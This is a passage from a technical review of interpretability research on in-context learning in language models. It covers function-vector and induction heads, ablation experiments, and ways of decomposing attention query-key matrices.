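| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

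The vector identifies the task but does not contain the answer, since it is an average over prompts with different queries. Adding it in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that later layers still have to compute the antonym of the query. When Todd and colleagues translated the vectors into words, they often found the kind of word that the task produces, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vector.

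The ten heads attend mainly from the last token to the answers in the examples, so their query-key products select positions. But "cold" alone doesn't show that the task is antonyms. Earlier layers have presumably already added information about its relation to "hot". *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) uses the same extraction method for relations between objects in images.

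Averaging over many prompts hides how the examples in a single prompt combine. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each example contributes a small signal about the task and that these signals approximately add up. The model also gives more weight to examples that make the task clear. In a list of plurals, "cat: cats" is clearer than "sheep: sheep", which could equally be an example of copying. As with colour and shape, a head can favour the clearer example only if earlier layers have supplied information about which one it is.

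### Separating function-vector heads from induction heads

Induction heads read earlier examples too, so they could also be responsible for few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score measures prefix matching on repeated random tokens, as in Olsson and colleagues' test. The function-vector score is the rise in probability from Todd and colleagues' third step, averaged over tasks. They took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and function-vector heads. The largest Pythia model has 1,024 heads, so this gives about 20 of each.

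Seven of the twelve models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the groups overlapped by only 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. The scores were still correlated, and in most models the heads in each group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score.

This correlation affected the first ablation experiment, in which Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of heads with their averages. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy most. Removing induction heads lowered it less, but still more than removing random heads. The difference between function-vector and induction heads shrank as they removed more heads, probably because the two sets overlapped more.

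To control for this, the researchers removed induction heads except those in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list exact values.

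The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because they are selected for outputs that improve few-shot answers, while induction heads are selected for their attention on random tokens. We would therefore expect removing function-vector heads to hurt few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others, which shows that the same heads matter across tasks. Their more informative result is that large models lose little few-shot accuracy when induction heads with low function-vector scores are removed. This control leaves open whether heads that score high on both tests use induction to build the function vector.

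### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve throughout training.

Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, Yin and Steinhardt show that the induction score of head 8.17 rose early and then fell as its function-vector score grew. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

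Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps models learn function vectors and is later replaced by them. This would explain why induction appears first, but not why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with other mechanisms, so their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts accuracy.

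The order of events does not show that function vectors need induction heads to form. A direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still appear, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work. They also do not analyse the query-key weights of the heads that change, so we do not know whether these heads replace their old matching rule or add a new one to it.

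### Pattern tasks that depend on induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, ranked heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages.

In one task, the examples label a sequence "Foo" if it alternates two letters, such as X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random, such as Z E W F. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". When the model has to label "mango shark", the examples cannot include "mango monkey", so the model has to match categories, not just repeat a word's earlier label.

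The table shows accuracy with ten examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and task | Intact model | 3% of heads removed, induction | Induction attention blocked in those heads | 3% of heads removed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
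| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

Even removing 1% of Llama's heads, or about ten, lowered accuracy on the letter task to 59.7%, compared with 85.9% for random heads.

Blocking attention keeps the heads but prevents them from attending to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In InternLM2, this did more damage than removing the heads. One possible reason is that softmax weights must still sum to one, so a blocked head attends more to other tokens and may add misleading information.

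The effect also appeared in more familiar tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved when they added ten examples to a prompt that had none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing 1% of its heads reduced this improvement by 63.8% if they were induction heads and by 11.8% if they were chosen at random. On hate speech detection, however, removing induction heads did not clearly reduce the improvement more than removing random ones.

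### How much the choice of measure explains

Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy, while Olsson and colleagues studied falling loss, and this difference largely explains why their findings seem to disagree. Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain why their findings conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with the effects of function-vector heads that happened to have high induction scores. Crosbie and Shutova, for example, did not measure function-vector scores, so they could not exclude those heads. Yin and Steinhardt's own first experiment had the same problem.

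Their blocking experiment does not rule out this explanation, because it targets induction attention but could also disable a function-vector head. At the last colon of a letter prompt, it blocks attention to every label that followed an earlier colon. Those labels are the answers in the examples, which is where Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads mainly attend.

Differences between the tasks may also matter. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the prompt, so a head can produce the answer by finding a similar example and copying its label. Many tasks in Yin and Steinhardt's collection, such as antonyms and capital cities, require a word that no example contains.

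In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue distinguish learning which labels are possible from learning the task itself. Crosbie and Shutova compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so their ablations must disrupt how the model chooses between those labels. A failure to recognise the set of labels can't explain their result.

Both conclusions could therefore be right for different tasks. We could test this by measuring the function-vector scores of Llama-3's heads, then repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments while leaving the high-scoring heads intact. If accuracy still collapsed, these tasks would depend on induction heads that don't carry function vectors. Neither paper reports this experiment.

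### Separate routes for tokens and meanings

A test based on random tokens can miss heads that copy meanings instead of exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies concept-level induction heads, which copy whole words. When a word spans several tokens, these heads learn during training to attend to the last one. This is a sensible place to read the word's meaning, because the last token is the only one that could attend to all the others in earlier layers.

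In one task, the prompt contains a numbered list of French words followed by their English translations, with the last translation missing. Another uses nonsense sequences that the model has to copy exactly. Feucht and colleagues ablated each kind of head in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Heads removed | Copying nonsense | Translations, synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level induction heads | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy falls much more slowly |
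| Concept-level induction heads | Remains intact | Accuracy falls quickly |

The two routes can therefore operate separately. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's finding that models can do many few-shot tasks without ordinary induction heads, but it complicates the idea that function-vector heads do everything else these tasks require. In the translation task, a function vector could specify translation into English, but some other head still has to retrieve the French word from far back in the prompt.

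The translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in their 13-billion-parameter model may have had this second role, since it attended to the right word but was poor at copying random tokens. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, which studies question answering with retrieved documents, also suggests that some heads specialise in the task and others in retrieving information.

### When the prompt supplies a new rule

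Function vectors work well for antonyms and capital cities, which a language model has largely learned before it reads the prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, use a task whose rule changes with every prompt. A simplified prompt might contain the following:

| Words in the prompt | Form |
|---|---|
| small dap | dap-il |
| big trum | trum-or |
| one fen | fen-um |
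| many pab | pab-nak |
| small one gib | gib-il-um |
| small many vok | vok-il-nak |
| big one zud | zud-or-um |
| big many wug | ? |

The correct answer is "wug-or-nak", which combines the endings for "big" and "many". A model that copies the closest example, "big one zud", will answer "wug-or-um". Since no example combines "big" with "many", the model has to build the answer from separate parts of the prompt.

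Of 17 models, six clearly favored the copied answer, eight clearly favored the correct one, and three were in between. Size alone did not determine the result, since Pythia with 12 billion parameters favored the copied answer and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion favored the correct one.

Yang and colleagues then blocked attention from the answer position to particular tokens. Pythia-2.8B normally made the copied answer about 8 times as likely as the correct one, in geometric average. Blocking attention to the ending in the closest example made the correct answer about 13 times as likely as the copied one. For Qwen3-8B, the important token was the requested value, such as "many". The model normally made the correct answer much more likely, but blocking this token made the copied answer about 4.5 times as likely as the correct one.

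The copying models had information about which value the query requested, but they usually could not use it to build a combination the prompt had not shown. The researchers patched the vector for the requested value with one from a prompt that asked for the other value. Every model could then switch to the corresponding combination if it had already appeared in the prompt, but the Pythia models rarely switched when they had to construct it.

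In OLMo-2-7B, an open model with many published training snapshots, these abilities developed at different times. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the requested value began to influence the answer more than the closest ending did. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change, because accuracy with four possible answers rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens. When it had no list of options, the model reached 15% accuracy at writing the missing form only at about 3.6 trillion tokens.

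### Changing the documents or penalising attention

Yang and colleagues continued pretraining SmolLM2-360M to find out what produces this change. In one experiment, they penalised ten heads that favoured copying whenever these heads attended from the answer position to the ending in the closest example. In another, they left the heads alone and added synthetic documents that define endings and then use them to answer queries.

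The penalty reduced the ten heads' attention to the ending almost to zero and changed the balance between the two candidate answers. But the model still never wrote the missing form correctly, and the closest ending influenced its answer more than the requested value did. Penalising ten random heads had no comparable effect.

With the synthetic documents, the requested value became more influential by the first checkpoint, after 50 million tokens. By the end of training, the model wrote the missing form on most prompts. This happened even when each document had shown every combination it later required, attached to a different word. The model therefore needed practice only with looking up and using temporary definitions, not with missing combinations.

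Yang and colleagues conclude that training has to build the ability to combine endings, and that suppressing copying does not release an existing ability. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. If the penalty had fully closed the copying route, blocking the closest ending afterwards should have had little direct effect on the answer. That ending still influenced the answer, which suggests that other heads still used it. A stronger test would suppress every route from that ending to the answer.

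In a larger experiment, synthetic documents made up 3% of the continued training data for SmolLM2-1.7B. After 50 million tokens, the copied answer's share of the two candidates' combined probability fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time. Real passages that merely contained definitions did not have this effect. Training with the synthetic documents changed the model's loss on ordinary text by less than 0.001.

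The improvement was fairly specific to the practised task. The synthetic documents used different words and endings from the test but had a similar format. In larger models, training on such documents did not reliably improve performance on other tests of combining rules.

Fine-tuning SmolLM2-1.7B on exercises based on real documents, with short definitions followed by questions, raised its accuracy on classification with made-up labels by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset, 17.2 on another and 3.7 on a third. It did not improve performance on the task with word endings. A model that can follow new definitions in one kind of prompt therefore may not be able to combine them in another.

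### A theory of function vectors without softmax

Function vectors usually appear in the middle layers of large models. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026), Ravin Raj and Gautam Reddy propose an explanation for why building these vectors should take several layers. Their theory replaces softmax attention with pooling, which averages information over all the examples.

Let x_i and y_i be the input and label of example i, and let Φ_ℓ be the function vector after ℓ layers. The next layer computes

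φ_{ℓ+1} = (1/N) Σ_i λ_{ℓ+1}(x_i, y_i, Φ_ℓ)

and appends the result to Φ_ℓ. The function λ determines what to measure in each example. In an optimal model, MLP blocks choose this function using what earlier layers have found, attention averages the measurements, and a final MLP block applies the completed function vector to the query.

Raj and Reddy test whether depth helps by limiting how many numbers the model can pass between tokens. They compare several layers that each pass a few numbers with one layer that passes the same total. The task is again linear regression, with noisy labels and a different vector θ for each prompt. Each average measures θ in a direction set by λ.

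If θ has a Gaussian distribution, depth gives no advantage. A measurement changes the best estimate of θ, but the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the result. The best directions are therefore fixed in advance, and the model can measure them all in one layer.

Depth helps when an early result changes what is worth measuring next. Suppose there are eight possible tasks, arranged as the endpoints of a tree with three levels of choices. Each choice corresponds to one coordinate of θ, whose sign gives the branch to follow. The tree has seven such coordinates, but only the three along the correct path are nonzero:

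1. The first layer measures the coordinate at the top of the tree. A positive sign means that the path goes right.
2. The second layer measures the coordinate on the right branch and ignores the one on the left.
3. The third layer does the same at the next choice, which identifies the task.

A single layer must choose all three measurements before the path is known. It could combine all four coordinates on the bottom level, since only one is nonzero, but the signal would be half as strong relative to the noise. This problem gets worse as the tree grows. In Raj and Reddy's example with eight levels, noise limits this one-layer strategy to about three levels, while the adaptive strategy can reach between five and six.

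Trained models largely behaved as predicted. With Gaussian tasks, deep and one-layer models had nearly the same error. With the tree, a deep model did better than both a one-layer model and the best strategy the researchers found that fixed all measurements in advance. But it did worse than their simple adaptive strategy, so training had not found the best solution.

They also replaced the matrices that produce the keys with those from a prompt with a different θ. Patching from an early layer onward caused large errors if the two tasks separated near the top of the tree. The effect disappeared when the tasks were close together or the patch began at a late layer. This supports the claim that early layers determine which features later layers measure.

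Here the model infers from the prompt which features matter, even though attention gives every example equal weight. In the main version of the architecture, however, an MLP block produces a new key matrix for each prompt. An ordinary transformer has fixed key weights and can only change the vectors they apply to. Raj and Reddy repeated the patching experiment in a conventional linear attention model and found that depth also helped in softmax models.

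The theory does not cover softmax, and its pooling differs from what researchers observe in pretrained models, where function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples and clearer examples receive more weight.

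## Reading query-key products in trained language models

Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in a prompt's examples, but attention weights alone do not show which features these heads respond to. That information should be in each head's query-key product W, which weights pairs of features. We can expand W in any set of directions, but to read a head as a list of feature pairs, we need directions that the model uses as features, and few enough of them to examine.

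### Choosing directions from the matrix alone

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to obtain directions from a matrix. It writes W as

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

The numbers σ_k, called singular values, are positive and in decreasing order. The vectors u_k all have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors v_k. The score becomes

s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j).

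Each term multiplies the reading token's component along u_k by the component along v_k of the token being read, and by a fixed weight. The pair u_1 and v_1 has the highest score of any pair of unit vectors. Each later pair has the highest score among unit vectors at right angles to the earlier ones. A head with 64 dimensions has at most 64 terms.

If every u_k and v_k pointed along a feature, the decomposition would be the list we want. For example, suppose a head pairs "name expected" with "name" at weight 3, and "year expected" with "year" at weight 1. If the name features lie on the first axis and the year features on the second, W is diagonal with entries 3 and 1. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and its left and right singular vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), up to sign, so SVD recovers both pairs.

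Now suppose both weights are 2. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give a valid decomposition, but so do (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), used on both sides. If the reading token expects a name and the other token is a name, the two versions divide the score as follows:

| Singular vectors | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2 |

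Both versions describe the same head and give identical scores, but in the second, each direction mixes names with years. Any other rotation of the two vectors would also give the same scores, and W alone doesn't identify the version that matches the features.

Exact ties are unlikely in a trained model, but near ties cause almost the same trouble. If the two zeros in W become 0.01, the singular values become 2.01 and 1.99, and the singular vectors turn by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), though the scores hardly change. Only the plane that contains both vectors is then meaningful. This is one reason to look for subspaces instead of single directions, as Lee and colleagues do. They applied their method to a toy model and to large language models, and in the language models they identified query-key subspaces for categories of meaning and for features that bind items in the prompt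 together.

### When singular vectors match features

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when SVD finds the right directions. Their toy model represents 20 features in only 10 dimensions, so the feature directions have to overlap. Each token is a sum of randomly chosen features with random strengths. They trained the model to make the features recoverable from the token and to make a single softmax head match a target attention pattern. The target comes from a table of how much each pair of features should add to a score. Training can change both W and the feature directions.

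Without the head, the features formed ten opposite pairs, one for each dimension. The researchers then trained a head to attend whenever the reading token contained one chosen feature and the token being read contained another. W ended up with a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. These features also became orthogonal to all the others.

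The alignment also held with more pairs. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, with target weights from 26 down to 7. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. In a smaller run with four pairs, the singular vector for the strongest pair settled at around step 1,500. The next settled by about step 4,000, and its feature then shifted abruptly. Franco and colleagues suggest that W aligns with the most important features first, while features move apart to interfere less with each other. In the runs they report with several pairs, they gave each pair a different target weight, so they did not test what happens when singular values are equal.

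The paper derives what the singular vectors should be for a single pair. Let x be the chosen feature of the reading token, and let C be the sum of z z^T over all features z that reading tokens can have. The left singular vector is proportional to C⁻¹x, and the right one has the same form. If the features spread evenly in all directions, C is a multiple of the identity and the left singular vector points exactly along x.

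When features overlap, the direction in which a head tests for a feature can differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose reading tokens can have the features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head should respond only to the first. The formula gives the singular vector (0.8, −0.6), whose cosine similarity with the first feature is 0.8. This vector is at right angles to the second feature, which therefore adds nothing to the score. The singular vector is the direction in which the head tests for the feature, and multiplying it by C converts it into the direction in which the model writes the feature. In the toy model, this correction improved the match.

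The proof is weaker support for alignment than it may seem, because the form of the singular vectors follows from the proof's choice of target matrix. With more features than dimensions, generally no W can respond to one pair and give exactly zero for all the others. The proof therefore uses the closest matrix in the least-squares sense as its target, and shows that training recovers it.

A second theorem allows features to spread unevenly, but only if a measure of unevenness stays below 0.5. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure at between 10 and 55 across GPT-2's layers, so the theorem doesn't apply there. They also tested the toy model by fixing its features with unevenness in that range and training only the head. The average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range, so this experiment is better evidence than the theorem for realistic conditions.

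### Few terms per score in GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of alignment. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and each lies along a singular vector, then a few terms of the SVD should account for the score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they decomposed the score of the attended token minus the average score of the other tokens.

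The experiments used a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Tom left the office, Tom gave the keys to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved. In Pythia-160M, these heads typically needed only one to four singular vectors to reach the full score difference, and the number fell during training. GPT-2's heads also needed few singular vectors in most cases, across 128 prompts with different names, objects and wording. The pattern was much less concentrated in some heads than in others.

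The concentration depends on the directions of the singular vectors, not only on the sizes of the singular values. It disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random and left the singular values unchanged. In some heads, the largest contributions came from the smallest singular values, so someone who examined only the first few singular vectors of those heads would miss the directions that mattered on these prompts.

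The count of singular vectors can make a score look simpler than it is, because counting stops once the sum of the largest terms reaches the total. If the terms are 6, 1 and −2, the total is 5 and the count is one, even though the −2 term is a substantial part of the score. Franco and colleagues also used a sparsity measure that includes negative terms at full magnitude, and it showed the same trend during Pythia's training.

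A concentrated score does not show what its directions mean. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) had already used the method to trace parts of the same circuit in GPT-2 and identify the features that its heads use to communicate. Franco and colleagues rely on such earlier studies for evidence that the directions are interpretable, and do not themselves examine the features of real models. They also mention that some singular vectors may follow directions shared by very many features, in which case a vector would not represent any one of them.

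### Tracing one prediction through pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues first find features with sparse autoencoders, then use W to expand the attention score over pairs of features and list the terms by size. Unlike singular vectors, these features need not be at right angles, and each has a description based on the texts that activate it.

They also record how much each head contributes to the effect of one feature on another, because explaining a score is only useful if the head matters for the prediction. One of their prompts mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The traced mechanism has three parts:

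1. A group of heads attends from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". Their scores come mainly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" and a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt". These heads give the vector for "Sally" the information that an aunt has this name.
2. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to "Sally". The feature pairs in their scores favour names in general, and names of aunts and uncles in particular.
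3. The output-value maps of these heads turn "Sally" features into features that promote "Sally" as the next token.

This has the structure of an induction circuit, but the feature that matters is broader than "the previous token was Aunt". To test its role, the researchers weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where certain heads compute their scores, leaving the information those heads copy unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt instead. Here a feature on the key side of W affects both the attention and the answer.

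The intervention covered roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers held the attention of all other heads fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that when the other heads are not held fixed, later ones compensate by attending where they previously did not. Many heads therefore contribute to selecting "Sally", and reading any one head's matrix would explain only part of the selection.

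Kamath and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. A list of terms explains one score, but the attention weight also depends on competing scores. Their method calculates both positive and negative terms at every position, but a person still has to search for the inhibitory effects that matter. They also leave out position. If a prompt named two aunts, "Sally" should attend to the nearer title, but the feature pair "first name" and "title preceding name" does not explain how the model would select it. The autoencoders also fail to capture part of each vector, which leaves an error term with no interpretation.

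*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a map of a head's pair weights, with one entry for every pair of features. It warns against simply reading off the largest values, although this would be simpler than examining individual prompts. The entries assume that both features are present at unit strength. A pair with weight 10 whose features each reach a strength of only 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score, while a pair with weight 1 whose features each reach a strength of 3 adds 9.

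Explanations of individual prompts have the opposite weakness. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". The head attends from the second token to the first, and the feature pairs were the expected ones, such as "current token is 1" with "current token is 776". But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that none of the lists of pairs they had looked at suggested.

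### Pair weights derived from the training text

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derive W from the training text, whereas SVD and sparse autoencoders start from a trained model. Their transformer has several attention layers and no MLP blocks. Each word in the vocabulary has its own coordinate, so each entry of W is the weight on a pair of words. They assume the weights start very small, work out the first steps of gradient descent, and keep the largest term for each matrix.

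Three tables of word statistics are enough to build these terms:

- The bigram mapping B records which word directly follows which. Its entry for words a and b is P(a)P(b|a) − P(a)/V, where P(a) is the frequency of a, P(b|a) is how often b comes next, and V is the size of the vocabulary.
- The interchangeability mapping, B^T B, gives a high value to frequent words that tend to follow the same words. In a collection of children's stories, "happy" goes with "sad" and "excited".
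- The context mapping records which words occur anywhere earlier in the text. For "fish", these include "pond" and "lake".

The output layer begins as a copy of the bigram mapping. The value maps combine the bigram and context mappings, and the query-key products combine all the information needed to find useful earlier words. In the text "the pond contains fish", the context mapping links "fish" with "pond", and the interchangeability mapping extends the link to words that play a similar role to "fish". The model has to predict "fish" when its current token is "contains", so training raises the entry of W for "contains" as the reading word and "pond" as the word being read. The full calculation also subtracts an average over the earlier words and then averages over the whole training text. Each entry then measures how much one word usually helps to predict what comes after another.

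After s steps with learning rate η, the output layer has grown in proportion to sη, the value maps in proportion to (sη)², and the query-key products in proportion to (sη)⁴, for larger s. Attention therefore starts to change last. The output weight also grows before the attention weights in the list-of-pairs model of Muşat and colleagues.

Im and colleagues checked the result in a three-layer model with a vocabulary of 3,000 words, trained on short stories. With a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem's conditions allow only about five steps, but the trained weights kept a cosine similarity of over 0.998 with the predicted weights for 100 passes through the data. With a rate ten times higher, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and still above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, equivalent to guessing evenly among all 3,000 words, to 5.35, equivalent to guessing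 among about 210, so the model was still weak.

They then compared the theory with Pythia-1.4B. Because this model has MLP blocks and many heads per layer, they fed it single tokens, averaged the query-key products of each layer's heads, and converted the average into a table of word pairs. Early in training, the table agreed strongly with the theory in every layer but the first. Agreement later declined, starting in the earlier layers. Heads in the middle layers began to differ from each other sooner than heads elsewhere.

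This comparison can't distinguish a head that attends to the predicted words from one that avoids them all, because it uses the tables' covariance matrices, and reversing the sign of every entry in a table doesn't change its covariance matrix. The comparison also ends at step 512 of 143,000, while Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia models at around step 1,000. The theory thus describes a starting point, in which W stores fixed associations between words, rather than the heads that later perform most in-context learning.

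### Symmetric and antisymmetric parts

We can study some properties of W without identifying any features. In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, Andrew O'Desky splits W into a symmetric part S = ½(W + W^T) and an antisymmetric part T = ½(W − W^T). Swapping the two tokens leaves S's contribution unchanged and reverses the sign of T's. A head that matches tokens with the same feature can have an entirely symmetric W, but an induction head needs an antisymmetric part.

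O'Desky examined 9,512 heads in 14 models, the largest with 24 billion parameters, and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of S were negative in every head. O'Desky proves that this even split follows from the way W is built from separate query and key maps, unless those maps overlap in a special way. An untrained head has the same split, so the number of negative eigenvalues is not evidence of what a head has learned. An earlier study of one GPT-2 head had found 33 negative eigenvalues among the largest 64 and proposed that they make the head suppress certain tokens.

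For example, suppose W contains a single feature pair with weight 1, and the two features lie on different axes. S then has two entries of ½, one on each side of the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are ½ and −½. If the two feature directions instead have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues become 0.95 and −0.05. One eigenvalue is still positive and the other negative, but their sizes now reflect how similar the paired features are.

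Training does affect the sizes of the eigenvalues. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweighed the negative ones in 57% of heads, the negative outweighed the positive in 14%, and the rest were nearly balanced. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of heads were also more symmetric than random matrices of the same shape. For models with rotary position encodings, these measurements describe W at a distance of zero, so they may not hold for tokens that are far apart.

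The signs of W's eigenvalues can reflect what a head does. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and found two groups of heads that attend from the colour to "banana". The eigenvalues tended to be positive in the group that attends when the colour fits, and negative in the group that attends when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads moved their attention and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No".

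*How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) proposes that the query-key products of heads important for in-context learning are learned similarity metrics. Strictly, such a metric must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, and by O'Desky's theorem nearly every possible W fails this test. The proposal can still hold in a looser sense if W measures similarity between the features that a head usually encounters, or compares the two tokens after transforming each in its own way. The matching heads in the convergence proofs of Huang and colleagues fit the first description, and induction heads fit the second.

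O'Desky also reports that trained query-key products generally have a large effective rank, meaning that many directions contribute to W. A complete list of pairs for a head would therefore be long. This is compatible with the short lists in Pythia and GPT-2, because those lists cover only one task, while W is used for every text the model processes.

It may also split a single rule into pieces. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and continue dialogues. The score came from a different pair of features in each task, but the pairs followed the same pattern. A feature at the reading position indicated what kind of content should come next, and a feature at the other position marked content of that kind. The "correct answer" feature and its counterparts for other tasks were nearly at right angles in the residual stream,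 but the head's key map brought them close together. Their best guess is that the head does one thing. They also suspect that for some real heads, no sum of heads with a single pair of directions each is a good approximation.

### From attention to the model's output

Even a complete list of pairs would explain only the attention scores, and a high score does not determine what a head copies. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that, in rhyming verse, attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The largest term in its score pairs features for the two similar sounds. The head then copies the line break, as an induction head would, and so signals that the line should end. Someone who looked only at the query-key product might have guessed that the head supplies a rhyme.

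The same head can also attend for unrelated reasons. The head that links the two parts of a year also links the pieces of long words, and it attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model measure line length. The vectors it writes in these three cases form separate clusters, so later layers could tell them apart.

An attention map can mislead even about why a score is high, because it shows tokens and not the features that earlier layers have added to them. In a text about Zambia, Luger and colleagues found that a head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the token "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia into the vector for "a", and the later head tends to attend between places that do not belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08.

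Testing whether the output depends on a head requires an intervention. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) first looks for heads that attend to the relevant position far more than they would if attention were spread evenly, then removes them together and compares the effect with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. In a model with 51 million parameters that had to retrieve a code word from earlier in its prompt, removing four such heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Removing four others from the same layer made no difference.

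The comparison is necessary because strong attention is common. In Pythia-410M and the models with about a billion active parameters, Xu found that at least 70% of heads attended chiefly to the first token, whatever the text. The induction results for the three largest models are less convincing than the code-word results. Removing the heads with the strongest induction pattern produced at least 94% of the largest accuracy drop Xu could get by removing such heads, but the intact models were only 1 to 5% accurate on this test.

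The interventions on "Sally" and "banana" test the selector reading more directly, since they change only the features that enter the query-key product and then follow the effect through attention to the answer. Kamath and colleagues intervened in the same way on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The heads that choose the option respond to a "correct answer" feature at "1945". When the researchers suppressed this feature there and added it to another option, the model's answer changed. Here W selects a position by a feature that already contains the answer to the question. Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, but the inputs from other tokens ended up in the error terms.

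## From small models to production systems: what carries over and what does not

Anthropic's researchers have traced single predictions through Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the most complete explanations of in-context learning cover networks with one or two layers. One way to find out how far to trust small models is to test predictions from them in large ones. Part 4.2 of the *Physics of Language Models* series (Allen-Zhu, 2025) did this for the design of whole architectures. Its predictions came from Part 4.1, which trained models with under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks such as following a chain of links in the prompt.

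### Small-scale predictions in models of up to 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, most of them on one trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Sixteen are transformers built like Meta's Llama. The other 48 are linear models, which replace softmax attention with a memory of fixed size, and they come in three kinds:

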